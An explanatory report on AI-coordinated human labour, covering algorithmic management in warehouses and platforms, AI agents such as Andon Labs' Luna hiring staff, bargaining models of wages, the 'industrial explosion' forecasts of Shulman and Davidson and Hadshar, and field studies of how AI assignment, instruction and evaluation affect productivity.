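# AI-Coordinated Human Labour: Whether It Will Spread, and What It Would Do to Wages

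## What AI-coordinated labour is and how wages are set

AI-coordinated human labour is work in which software makes a substantial part of the decisions about who does what, when, how or for how much pay. Ride-hailing drivers and food couriers have worked this way for about a decade. Warehouses, hospitals, shops and offices now use similar software with ordinary employees, and since early 2026 a few AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) have recruited people for jobs that must be done in person. Whether the arrangement spreads and how it affects pay depend on which decisions the software makes and how employers and workers arrive at a wage.

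### A picker's shift

A warehouse picker collects goods from the shelves to fill customers' orders. The shift described below is an illustration, but each part of it is in use at one firm or another.

On Thursday a warehouse picker's phone shows next week's roster, which software has drawn up from a forecast of orders without a supervisor choosing the hours. When the shift starts, a voice in the picker's headset names an aisle, a shelf and an item. Large warehouses often put incoming stock wherever there is room, so the same shampoo may sit in four different aisles, and a picker could not find it without the software. The software also orders the stops to shorten the walk. It times the work from one barcode scan to the next and scores those times against a target speed, which it has also set. The score determines the picker's monthly bonus. The picker still has to walk to each shelf, find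 the right item in a crowded bin, and pick it up without breaking anything.

Surveys cover most of these decisions separately. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief based on a survey of over 6,000 managers in six countries, lists fifteen uses of algorithmic management software. Four instruct workers (schedules, activities, clients, how to do a task), seven monitor them (including their speed, location and fatigue), and four evaluate them through targets, rewards, sanctions and leaderboards. A worker can easily be subject to some of these uses and not others. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found automated direction most common among industrial operators and automated evaluation most common among clerical workers.

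The firm also chooses what the software is for. A picking system can record how fast each person handles a given product, how far they walk and how often they bend, according to Loginext's *The right man in the right place?*, an article on a logistics trade site. A warehouse can use that record to give each order to whoever is quickest at it, or to share out the bending so that fewer people hurt their backs.

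### Four degrees of coordination

Such software is usually called algorithmic management, which means programs, with or without AI, that automate some of a manager's tasks. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a review for the EU agency Eurofound, traces the term to a 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues on how ride-hailing platforms oversee their drivers. Surveys generally count programs that learn from data together with those that follow fixed if-then rules. Their findings are therefore only indirect evidence about the AI agents of 2026, which can do much more.

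Researchers have sorted these systems by function in half a dozen ways. Sorting them into four levels by how much the worker still decides is more useful for analysing pay.

The lightest form of AI coordination is advice that a worker may ignore. A postal worker whose device suggests a route, for example, can take another if a gate is locked. But if ignoring the suggestion lowers the worker's score, the suggestion is close to an order. Advice given to a manager may also reach the worker as an order, because a busy manager approves whatever the system suggests. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. Riso and colleagues argue that this stops firms from escaping the rules by adding a human who only nominally makes the decision.

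Automated assignment and scheduling come next. Software assigns shifts and jobs, but workers decide how to do the work. For example, ride-hailing apps assign passengers to drivers, and rostering programs set nurses' shifts. According to the Joint Research Centre, automatic rosters are the most common form of algorithmic management in the EU, followed closely by automatic task allocation.

The picker with the headset is told what to do at each step, which leaves much less to decide. Industrial Supply's *The intuitive warehouse, how voice technology accelerates picking*, a trade article, recommends spoken instructions over a hand-held scanner because they leave the picker's eyes free to notice a reversing forklift. The job itself doesn't require a firm to direct pickers this closely. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* tested a system that gave them more say.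 The system ran for three weeks in a working warehouse, and researchers tracked 18 volunteers' job satisfaction, heart rate and number of order lines picked throughout the study.

In the fullest form of AI-coordinated labour, an AI agent hires people and pays them. The best-known case is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Its owner, the startup Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. Blooloop, a trade site for visitor attractions, reported that Luna also posted job listings, held phone interviews and chose staff. According to Fortune (2026), an agent at a café that Andon Labs runs the same way followed the same steps to recruit a barista, from the advertisement to the offer.

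Even here, the agent relies on people. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. When one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but did not apply the attendance policy it had written. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs had to prompt the agent to search its memory for the policy. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. By August 2026, the shop had made sales but no profit.

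RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people one task at a time. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low, according to Semafor. Hiring by agents seems to be a minority of the site's business. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from the end of May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. The requester was labelled "human" on 676 listings, an agent or bot on 72 and "other" on 31. The labels can't be checked against public data, and the 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, quotes the site's founder as saying that most listings come from people who run or use agents. One listing, placed by a Hungarian artist, paid someone $70 in October to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that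 read "An AI hired me for this job."

### Tools, checkers and the "human in the loop"

In AI-coordinated labour, AI software issues instructions and a person carries them out. Many people work with AI without taking direction from it. A translator who asks a chatbot for a first draft and then rewrites it is using a tool, because the translator decides what to ask for and what to keep. A bank clerk who approves or rejects an AI system's loan decisions is checking its output, and the software does not tell the clerk how to judge them.

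People use "human in the loop" to describe all three. Riso and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for a human who takes part in the decision, which excludes the picker with the headset. The loose usage matters for pay because it groups together workers who sell different things. The translator and the clerk sell judgement, while the picker increasingly sells time and physical work. The distinction applies to tasks more than to people, because one person can do all three kinds of work in a day. A shop assistant, for example, might follow a program's restocking list in the morning and check its draft order to a supplier after lunch.

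### What sets a wage

An employer will not keep paying more for an hour of work than that hour brings in. The marginal product of labour is the extra output a firm gets from one more hour of work. If a picker collects 60 items an hour, and each item earns the warehouse 50 cents after its other costs, the marginal product is worth $30 an hour, which is the most the firm can pay without losing money.

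The least it can pay depends on the worker's outside option, meaning what the worker would have if they left the job, such as another job's pay or benefits. If a supermarket nearby pays $18 an hour, that wage is the outside option. A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they will accept a job or task. It can differ from the outside option when jobs differ in more than money. Someone who hates working against a clock may want $20 from the warehouse although the supermarket pays $18. Requests for proof can also create a difference. YeckehZaare found that 37% of listings on RentAHuman asked for a photo as proof of completion and 31% for proof of identity, and a sensible worker weighs that trouble and loss of privacy against the posted pay. For simplicity, this example assumes that the picker's reservation wage equals the outside option of $18.

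Any wage between $18 and $30 leaves both sides better off than if they parted. Where it ends up is a matter of bargaining over the $12 between them:

wage = outside option + worker's share × (marginal product − outside option)

If the two sides split the gap evenly, the picker earns $24. The worker's share is larger when a replacement is hard to find or train, or when a union bargains for everyone at once. Competition between employers affects pay mostly by changing the outside option. If a nearby warehouse would pay the same picker $28, the outside option is $28 rather than the supermarket's wage. An employer whose workers cannot easily leave can hold pay well below the marginal product, which economists call monopsony power. Some employers pay more than the outside option so that workers fear losing the job and keep up their effort. This higher wage is called an efficiency wage.

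If the warehouse brings in the headsets and picking rises from 60 items an hour to 80, output per hour rises by a third. The effect on pay depends on what else changes.

| Situation | Marginal product | Outside option | Worker's share of the gap | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | $30 | $18 | one half | $24.00 |
| Output rises and nothing else changes | $40 | $18 | one half | $29.00 |
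| Other warehouses compete for pickers | $40 | $30 | one half | $35.00 |
| Newcomers can learn the job in a day | $40 | $18 | one quarter | $23.50 |
| Rivals adopt the software and the price of picking falls | $30 | $18 | one half | $24.00 |

The newcomers case worries people most. Before the headsets, a picker who knew the shelves was expensive to replace and so could ask for higher pay. The software gives the same knowledge to anyone who puts on the headset. The picker now produces more but earns 50 cents less an hour, while the amount the firm keeps rises from $6 to $16.50 an hour. In the last row, nobody at the warehouse gains. Once pickers at every firm pick 80 items an hour, competition cuts what a firm earns per item from 50 cents to 37.5 cents, and the benefit goes to the people who buy the shampoo.

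Pay may also fail to rise with output per worker because that figure is an average, which can differ from marginal product, the output added by one more hour of work. Suppose the warehouse has orders for 4,800 items a day, and picking them used to take 80 hours but now takes 60. Each hour produces more than before, but a 61st would add nothing because there would be nothing left to pick. Until orders grow, the firm has no reason to bid for more labour and some reason to cut hours. Real warehouses are rarely so rigid, because quicker and cheaper delivery tends to bring in more orders, but how many more is an empirical question.

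Economists call an input a complement to labour if more of it raises the value of an hour's work, and a substitute if more of it lowers that value. The headset that lifts the value of picking from $30 an hour to $40 is a complement, but the same headset is a substitute if the number of orders is fixed. It can also be a complement for newcomers, whose hours become worth far more, and a substitute for experienced pickers, who can no longer get as much for knowing the building. A complement raises the most a firm could pay for an hour's work, but does not oblige the firm to pay that much.

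There is some evidence of this gap between output and pay in real workplaces. In case studies of logistics firms in Italy, France, India and South Africa, the Joint Research Centre found that scanners, picking robots and forecasting tools generally raised productivity. Some of the South African workers had trained on the new technology and were frustrated that neither their job descriptions nor their pay reflected this. A few case studies cannot establish how common that is. In Italy and France, supervisors were present at the interviews, and the researchers treat much of what workers there said about job quality as inconclusive.

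The picker's wage thus depends first on whether AI direction raises output at all, and by anything like the third in the example. If it does, the wage depends on whether firms adopt it, for which jobs, and how the gain is split between the worker, the owners and the customers. The picker's total earnings also depend on how long the job lasts before a machine can do the reaching and gripping too. A picker who earns $35 an hour for two years and then nothing earns less overall than one who earns $24 an hour for twenty. The remaining question is at which of these steps organised workers or government regulation can change the outcome.

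## The case that people directed by AI come before robots

Some researchers expect that AI will be able to plan most physical work before robots can do it, and that firms will meanwhile gain a great deal by having AI direct people. A warehouse picker, for example, keeps the job as long as software can plan the route but no robot can reliably pull one bottle of shampoo out of a crowded bin. The claim that planning will come first is easier to defend than the claim about how much firms will gain.

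### Why AI direction would come first

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument in Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a podcast interview from June 2023. Shulman describes a world in which AI can already do nearly all the work of scientists, engineers and managers, but lacks hands for physical work. Workers would then be "more valuable for their hands than their heads". Robot makers were producing only hundreds of thousands of industrial machines a year, and some of the nicer ones cost about $50,000, whereas people already have billions of hands and smartphones. A worker with no training in a job could put on a headset connected to a phone, and the AI would see and hear through the phone and coach the worker through each movement.

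Shulman thinks AI direction could greatly raise output where pay is low. Average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. He suggests that bringing typical workers closer to rich-country productivity would multiply their output by five or ten. In rich countries, the gain would come from using workers' hands, which are idle most of the day. Even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If physical movement makes up about 10% of all work, as he supposes, moving everyone into it would give a rich country about ten times as much manual labour.

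In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman added that having AI direct workers would let firms grow faster. Makers of chips and chip-making machines struggle to expand quickly because skilled staff are scarce and take time to recruit and train. If AI supplied the engineering skill, new recruits would be "providing arms and legs to AIs until enough robots are constructed".

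In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide very fast industrial growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots run factories that build more robots and more factories. In the third, machines built at the scale of atoms do the same much faster. They put AI direction first because it needs only better software. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each person, redesign how whole factories run, and adjust the plans of large projects as people carry them out.

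Robots lag behind in this account for three reasons. Office work produces documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. AI also improves quickly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that the equivalent doubling for robots takes between one and four years. The biggest difference is that AI is easier to copy. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can run millions of copies, but a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them. Davidson and MacAskill kept the same order of stages in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast.

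AI advice also has to be cheap enough to give to a picker. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, AI typically costs far less than people for tasks it can already do, such as transcription and routine translation, and the price of a given level of ability falls rapidly every year.

The shortage of data on physical work also makes it harder for AI to direct people, because the AI has to know how a job is done. An AI system with no information about seized bolts will give a mechanic poor advice on freeing one. But the mechanic needs much less instruction than a robot would. "Turn it gently until it gives" is enough for someone who can feel the bolt, while a robot also needs software to control its grip and force. AI therefore needs much less detailed knowledge to start directing people than to replace them. Engineers could then use recordings of directed workers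 to train robots, which would help robots replace people in this work.

### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *The industrial explosion* (2025), they say this could happen within a few years. The estimate is the product of three factors, and they say they are uncertain about the size of each. The middle column below lists their factors, and the right-hand column shows what these imply for a single worker.

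| Factor | Total physical output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | × 2 | × 2 |
| Better-run firms | × 3 | × 3 |
| More manual workers | × 2 | × 1 |
| Combined | × 12, which they round to 10 | × 6 |

Davidson and Hadshar begin their estimate of the gain from better workers with pay. Labourers in the United States earn between $13 and $26 an hour. That range is weak evidence about skill, because the labourer on $26 may live in an expensive city, belong to a union or drive a machine that the one on $13 doesn't have. Comparisons of people within one firm are more informative. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation (a measure of how widely workers vary) above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. A worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times according to a similar study. If performance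 follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 700 is that good. The factor of two therefore assumes that AI can bring almost everyone up to that level.

How much a headset can narrow the gap between average and top workers depends on what causes it. Suppose the average warehouse picker collects 60 items an hour and the best collects 110. Some of the difference comes from knowing where items are, which software can tell the picker. The rest may come from physical advantages, such as longer legs, better eyesight and greater dexterity, which software can't provide. However, AI might also find methods that no picker has thought of, a possibility Davidson and Hadshar allow for.

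In a comment under *The industrial explosion*, David Manheim objected that the estimate could be far too low, because productivity may not follow a bell curve and the best workers may be many times better than the average. Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which people three standard deviations above the mean were 25 times as productive as the median. In a warehouse, that would mean picking 1,500 items an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, including the walk. Gaps that large are plausible in research or entertainment, where one person's work can reach millions of people, but they are physically impossible in most manual jobs.

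The threefold gain from better-run firms comes from three papers on how much firms differ in productivity. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as the average one. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations here, rather than the three they used for workers, because AI without advanced robots would improve a firm's physical equipment less and more slowly. This discount is sensible but rough. A leading warehouse may have newer conveyors, a site beside a motorway, or customers who pay extra for next-day delivery. If researchers measure output in dollars, the higher price looks like higher efficiency even if the warehouse ships no more parcels.

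Multiplying the two gains also assumes that they don't overlap. Davidson and Hadshar compare workers within a single firm, which keeps differences between firms out of the first factor, but the second can still include differences between workers. Top firms do well partly because they hire good people and train them thoroughly, and they would lose that advantage if AI brought every worker in the country up to the same standard. If better staff account for a factor of 1.5 in a top firm's threefold lead, better organisation and equipment add only a factor of 2, and the combined gain per worker is 4 instead of 6. If better equipment accounts for a further factor of 1.3, the gain is about 3. These shares are invented, but even with no overlap, the low ends of the published ranges (1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms) multiply to only about 2.6.

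Moving office workers into manual jobs does not raise output per worker. A warehouse that hires a second picker gets more items off the shelves, but neither picker works faster. So at most a factor of six of the tenfold gain could raise what a firm can afford to pay each person. The newcomers also compete for the same jobs. Davidson and Hadshar say in a footnote that wages for physical work might rise, but that this is less clear if the supply of workers grows a lot. They add that pay might become more equal, because workers who follow AI instructions are easier to swap for one another.

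If the manual workforce doubled, the new workers would need scanners, trucks and tools. Output per worker could fall if they had to share the existing equipment with current workers. A warehouse that now closes at night could add a night shift of former office workers using the same equipment, but a plant that already runs around the clock would have to buy more machines.

Shulman admits a similar gap in his own figure. He calls the gain of five to ten times a "naive view" because it ignores the delay while firms build new tools for their workers. The figure also relies on income differences between countries, which reflect much more than what workers know. A cleaner who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn several times as much for the same work. AI might supply some of what the richer country offers, such as well-organised employers, but it would not supply reliable electricity,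 good roads or customers with money to spend.

Physical output also needs materials and energy. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that a new mine takes over a decade of exploration and study, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. The authors replied that a fast-growing economy could build many mines at once, and that their analysis deliberately leaves out delays caused by red tape. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) models the American economy after robots and AI have become able to do every job. In that model, with today's production methods and everything beyond current consumption available for investment, energy supply takes 4.9 to 7.7 years to reach eight times its present level. For people directed by AI to raise output tenfold within a few years, AI would have to sharply cut the energy needed for each product.

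*AI industrial takeoff part 1* (2026), from the same series, reports that most economists expect far less from AI, a few percentage points of growth at best. Davidson and Hadshar's method can't settle the disagreement, because it measures how far the average worker and firm fall short of the best ones and assumes that AI can close the gap. A 2.6-fold gain per worker would still be enormous, whereas the picker's output in the earlier example rose by only a third.

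### How long the stage could last

Davidson and Hadshar expect the stage to end because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Once AI has brought workers close to that limit, further demand for physical work gives firms a reason to build robots. Davidson and Hadshar make two calculations of how quickly robots could multiply if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

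One estimate starts from American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) If they made only more buildings and equipment, they could double their stock in about two years. This calculation leaves out the cost of human labour and the time needed to build complex factories. Davidson and Hadshar think that running day and night would make up for the labour cost, and that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate that doubling would take roughly a year or less.

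The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual labourer in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked all three shifts and was twice as productive as the average person would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because rapid growth would require new factories, which take a year or two to build. Free AI engineering would shorten it to about a year or less. They trust this estimate less than the one from manufacturing. The same appendix later puts the initial doubling time at "a few years", so neither figure is precise.

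Shulman's version is faster. He compares a $50,000 robot with work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so the robot would pay for itself in months. He also expects manufacturers to convert car plants to make robots, as American industry converted to making weapons in the Second World War. The cars the world produces each year weigh about as much as a billion human-sized robots. In less than a year, he says, robots could be producing more than human physical labour does.

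Part of the robot's advantage in these calculations comes from good AI direction, which a directed worker also has. If Davidson and Hadshar's robot replaced people who were already twice as productive as today's average but earned today's wages, it would save only three shifts' pay, or $120,000 a year, and would take ten months to pay for itself.

More importantly, the calculations assume a robot that can do any physical task as well as a person and costs no more than today's machines, so they can't show when the stage will end. It will last until such a robot exists and manufacturers have then built enough of them, and payback times can be used to estimate only how long the manufacturing will take. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots made by May 2025. Reaching a billion, or about one for every three or four workers in the world, would take about 13 doublings, or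 13 years at one doubling a year. But they expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings, which would shorten that to between two and eight years. Converting car plants to make robots could shorten it further.

In the 2026 model of the American economy, there are about 20 million robots around four years after full automation becomes possible. Its author compares this with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that factories could be making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. According to the model, automating manufacturing doesn't take a large number of robots, so factory workers could be replaced well before the world has a billion.

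Some people expect AI to skip the stage or rush through it. One commenter on LessWrong argued that a powerful enough AI would first improve itself on existing computers and would then have little use for human labour or ordinary robots. The authors replied that they assume AI as capable as top human experts but no more so. Another commenter found their account close to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, but perhaps two to four times slower. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI can improve robot hands. If very capable AI solves the remaining problems of robotics within months, people will be needed only until factories have built enough robots. At Shulman's pace, the picker might have less than a year of higher pay.

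However, Shulman, Davidson and Hadshar all assume this stage starts once AI can do most expert work. Warehouses began directing pickers with far simpler programs, so AI-coordinated labour has already lasted longer than Shulman expects the stage to last. It also need not end everywhere at once. Davidson and Hadshar expect the human share of physical work to shrink gradually, with people keeping the tasks robots do worst. Shulman notes that wheels do much of what legs do, while good robotic hands are still expensive. A warehouse can therefore replace pickers' walking with wheeled machines, as some already do, long before it can replace their hands.

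## How much AI direction raises what workers produce

Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate comes from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones. Economists have also measured how output changes when workers start taking advice or orders from software. In the best-known study, output per hour rose by 15%. Some other studies found smaller gains, and one found a loss. Almost all the studies tested systems built before 2025, so they are better evidence about who gains from AI direction, and why, than about how much today's AI could add.

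### Assigning the work

A program that assigns work needs a list of jobs, a list of people and data about both. It decides who does which job or where each person goes next, and the worker does the rest. The method fails when the data leave out something important about the jobs or the people.

Taxi drivers earn nothing while they look for passengers. *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, by Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, studied an AI system that predicts where demand will be high and suggests a route through those areas. The system cut the time drivers spent searching, by 5% on average according to a 2021 draft by Kanazawa and colleagues. Only low-skilled drivers gained, which narrowed the productivity gap between them and high-skilled drivers by 14%. High-skilled drivers presumably already knew where to find passengers. Yet many low-skilled drivers did not use the system, according to AlphaGalileo's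 *AI narrows the productivity gap*, a press release about the study.

A 5% cut in search time raises output by less than 5%. If a driver spends half of each hour searching, the app saves a minute and a half per hour, enough for about 2.6% more fares. Some of those fares may be ones other drivers would have had, so each driver might gain less if every driver in the city used the app.

Assignment by software can also reduce output. In 2023, Peru's environmental enforcement agency had a large backlog of cases against companies and tested a program that assigned cases to its legal analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Some analysts got their cases from managers, and others got them from the program, which used each case's complexity, its legal deadline and the expected time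 for each stage. Analysts whose managers chose the cases finished about 40% of them on time. The program lowered that share by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-eighth.

Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the program did not match cases to experience. Its data did not include how well analysts wrote, knew an industry's case law, or coped with deadlines. The agency ran the program in June, before it had hired 34 of the 104 analysts who would receive the cases. The program also evened out workloads, which reduces output if some people work much faster than others.

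The same experiment tested a milder use of software by adding suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases. The dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mostly on cases that managers had assigned. Neither the program's lists nor the dates affected fines or appeals, so analysts do not seem to have traded quality for speed. Ferreira and Cermeño León caution that results might differ if managers could override the program's choices.

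Workers' beliefs about who assigns their work also affect how much they produce. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* describes a 15-day experiment with pickers at a warehouse of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Some pickers believed an algorithm had assigned their work, while others received it from a manager. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, across nearly 4,500 lists of items to pick, the first group was 15.6% to 17.9% more productive. Pickers considered assignment by algorithm fairer, and the largest gains came from those who cared most about fairness. A second field experiment gave a similar result.

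This gain came from motivation rather than better assignments, so it depends on workers continuing to trust the software. Two weeks is too short to show whether they will. A picker who notices after a few months that the same worker keeps getting the heaviest orders may stop seeing the software as fair.

### Giving instructions

Instruction software uses a record of the worker's activity, such as chat text or headset video, to determine what the worker should do or say next. The worker then follows the instruction or, in less strict systems, decides whether to. The instructions are useless if the software misinterprets the situation, and they save little time if something else is holding the worker up.

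The best field evidence comes from customer support, where the software only gives advice. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Generative AI at Work*, 2024) followed 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The company gave many of them a program built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. The program's developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

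Agents on the same team got the program at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not. Agents with the program resolved 15% more problems an hour, an increase of 0.30 over a base of 1.97. They finished chats faster and handled more of them at once, and customers were about as satisfied as before.

The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear change in output and a slight fall in quality. The researchers found no strong evidence that this pattern arose because weak performers often recover after a bad month anyway. Agents with two months' experience who used the program did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The likely explanation is that the program passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it.

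A randomised trial of a newer system found much smaller gains. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 fairly new support agents at Alibaba for four weeks in early 2024. About half received an assistant built on the company's Qwen language models, which suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster but finished whole chats only 1.1% faster. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem as often as before.

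Part of the reason is that agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. But Ni and colleagues estimate that even going from no use to constant use would shorten chats by only 4.1%. The assistant could directly affect only a small part of the work. An average chat took 466 seconds, including 36 spent identifying the problem and 261 spent waiting for customers to reply, so an instant diagnosis would have saved less than 8% of the time. The assistant also gave agents no new power to solve problems, because company rules still limited what they could offer.

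AI direction has similar limits in a warehouse. If a picker spends 6 of every 60 seconds working out where to go, perfect directions can remove those 6 seconds and a better route can shorten the walk, but neither makes it quicker to pull an item out of the bin.

There is less evidence on guidance for manual work. To guide someone through a repair, smart glasses have to recognise which step the worker has reached, which tool or part is relevant, and what the worker may do next. Benchmarks can test these abilities separately, but *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of the technology, warns that good scores cannot replace field evidence that the whole system improves work without adding distraction or privacy risks.

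The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) covers several small trials, most without AI direction. In one, ambulance crews in simulated emergencies wore glasses that let a doctor elsewhere see the scene and send instructions. The 15 teams analysed had fewer communication breakdowns with the glasses than with radio, but their calls took longer than by phone. In another, 18 people did half-hour work tasks on a laptop and on virtual displays, and their productivity did not differ significantly. In a third, workers used glasses to choose parts for a robot to fetch. The significant result was for choosing the parts, not for total assembly time.

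The ambulance trial is the closest of these to the headset Shulman describes, except that a human doctor did the AI's job. It suggests that an expert can direct another person's hands at a distance, but that explaining and listening take time. An AI system would have to cut that time or give advice good enough to make up for it.

### When workers ignore instructions or follow bad ones

Good instructions raise output only if workers follow them. In Alibaba's warehouses, a program tells packers which items go in which box and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages and that packing took longer as a result. Some departures were sensible because the packer had information that the program lacked. The researchers then changed the program to predict when a packer would switch to a larger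 box and allow for this in advance. In a large randomised experiment, the change reduced the share of targeted packages that packers switched to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced packing time for targeted packages by 4.5%.

The total loss from overriding was probably modest. Even if each of the 5.8% had taken twice as long to pack, total packing time would have risen by only about 6%.

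In customer support, the agents who followed AI suggestions most closely gained the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents adopted 38% of the suggestions they received. Output rose by about 10% among the fifth who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. Agents who ignored many suggestions may have been getting worse ones, or may have had less to gain, so these results do not prove that everyone should have followed more.

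Alibaba's support agents used the AI assistant's suggestions almost as often when its diagnosis looked wrong as when it looked right. Ni and colleagues checked whether the diagnosis matched the category that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated fifth of agents used the suggestions 40.4% of the time when the two matched and 37.0% of the time when they didn't. The highest-rated fifth used fewer suggestions but were hardly more selective, at 19.7% and 15.5%. A mismatch does not always mean that the AI was wrong, and agents could edit a suggestion before sending it. Still, the small gaps suggest that people find it hard to spot weak advice during a conversation.

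Having the assistant made the highest-rated agents perform worse. Their ratings fell by 0.28 points, and the share of their customers who returned with the same problem within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ratings for the lowest-rated fifth rose by 0.81 points. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant distracted top agents, because those who used it replied more slowly and spent more time on other customers' chats, although the evidence for the extra time is statistically weak. Bad advice does not seem to explain the difference, since the assistant's diagnoses matched about as often for both groups.

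Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than both AI alone and the best human decision-makers. Those experiments were about making decisions, where the result seems to favour strict obedience whenever the AI is better than the worker. In physical work, people often see things that the AI cannot, as some of the packers did, so a warehouse that punished every departure from the instructions would lose the sensible ones too.

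### Evaluating the work

Evaluation software compares a record of the work with a target or rule and produces a score, correction or penalty. The worker then adjusts or objects. Evaluation can raise output by teaching people to work better or by making them try harder. The effect on effort depends on how closely the firm watches them and what it pays.

Outages of the GPT-3 program at the support company give some evidence that it taught agents to work faster. During outages, agents who had used the program for three months still finished chats faster than before they got it, while agents who had used it for one month were not much faster. Before the program, agents got feedback from their managers in weekly sessions. Managers could review only a small fraction of chats, and they often told agents to be quicker without explaining how. The program gave agents examples of better replies during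 the chat.

This improvement appeared among agents who had followed the program's advice closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored it. Agents seem to have learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. The program rarely broke down, so the estimates are rough. It also gave suggestions rather than grades, so its effect may not carry over to software that only shows pickers they are 12% below target.

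People may resist software that judges them. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study of ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. When Wikipedia introduced ClueBot in 2010, it caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism, and it could overrule human editors. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. Editors objected to the program, and in response developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time.

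Resistance improved the software in this case. But the editors were volunteers who could leave without losing income, and they could appeal to a committee with power over the program. A picker who disputes a score may have nobody to appeal to, so errors may remain. A case study like this also cannot show whether editors got more or less done once ClueBot began judging their work.

A laboratory experiment in Poland compared people's output under a human supervisor and a humanoid robot. According to ScienceBlog, 63% of participants obeyed the robot, compared with 75% for the human, and people were considerably less productive under the robot. At Alibaba's warehouse, by contrast, pickers worked harder when they thought an algorithm was assigning their work. Perhaps people welcome software that assigns jobs without favouritism but dislike a machine that stands over them and gives orders. This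 is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the country and the kind of work.

### AI agents as managers

An AI agent that runs a business assigns work, instructs staff and evaluates them. Fortune reports that at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm, a lead agent acts as chief executive and passes purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents. These are the most complete trials so far of AI agents managing hired staff, and the results at the shop are poor.

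By September 2026, five months after the shop opened, the agent Luna had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reports from SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, gives examples of how Luna's direction wasted time. A reporter who wanted a soda could not buy it from the clerk at the counter and had to order it from Luna by telephone. Luna mistook the brand name Olipop for "lollipop".

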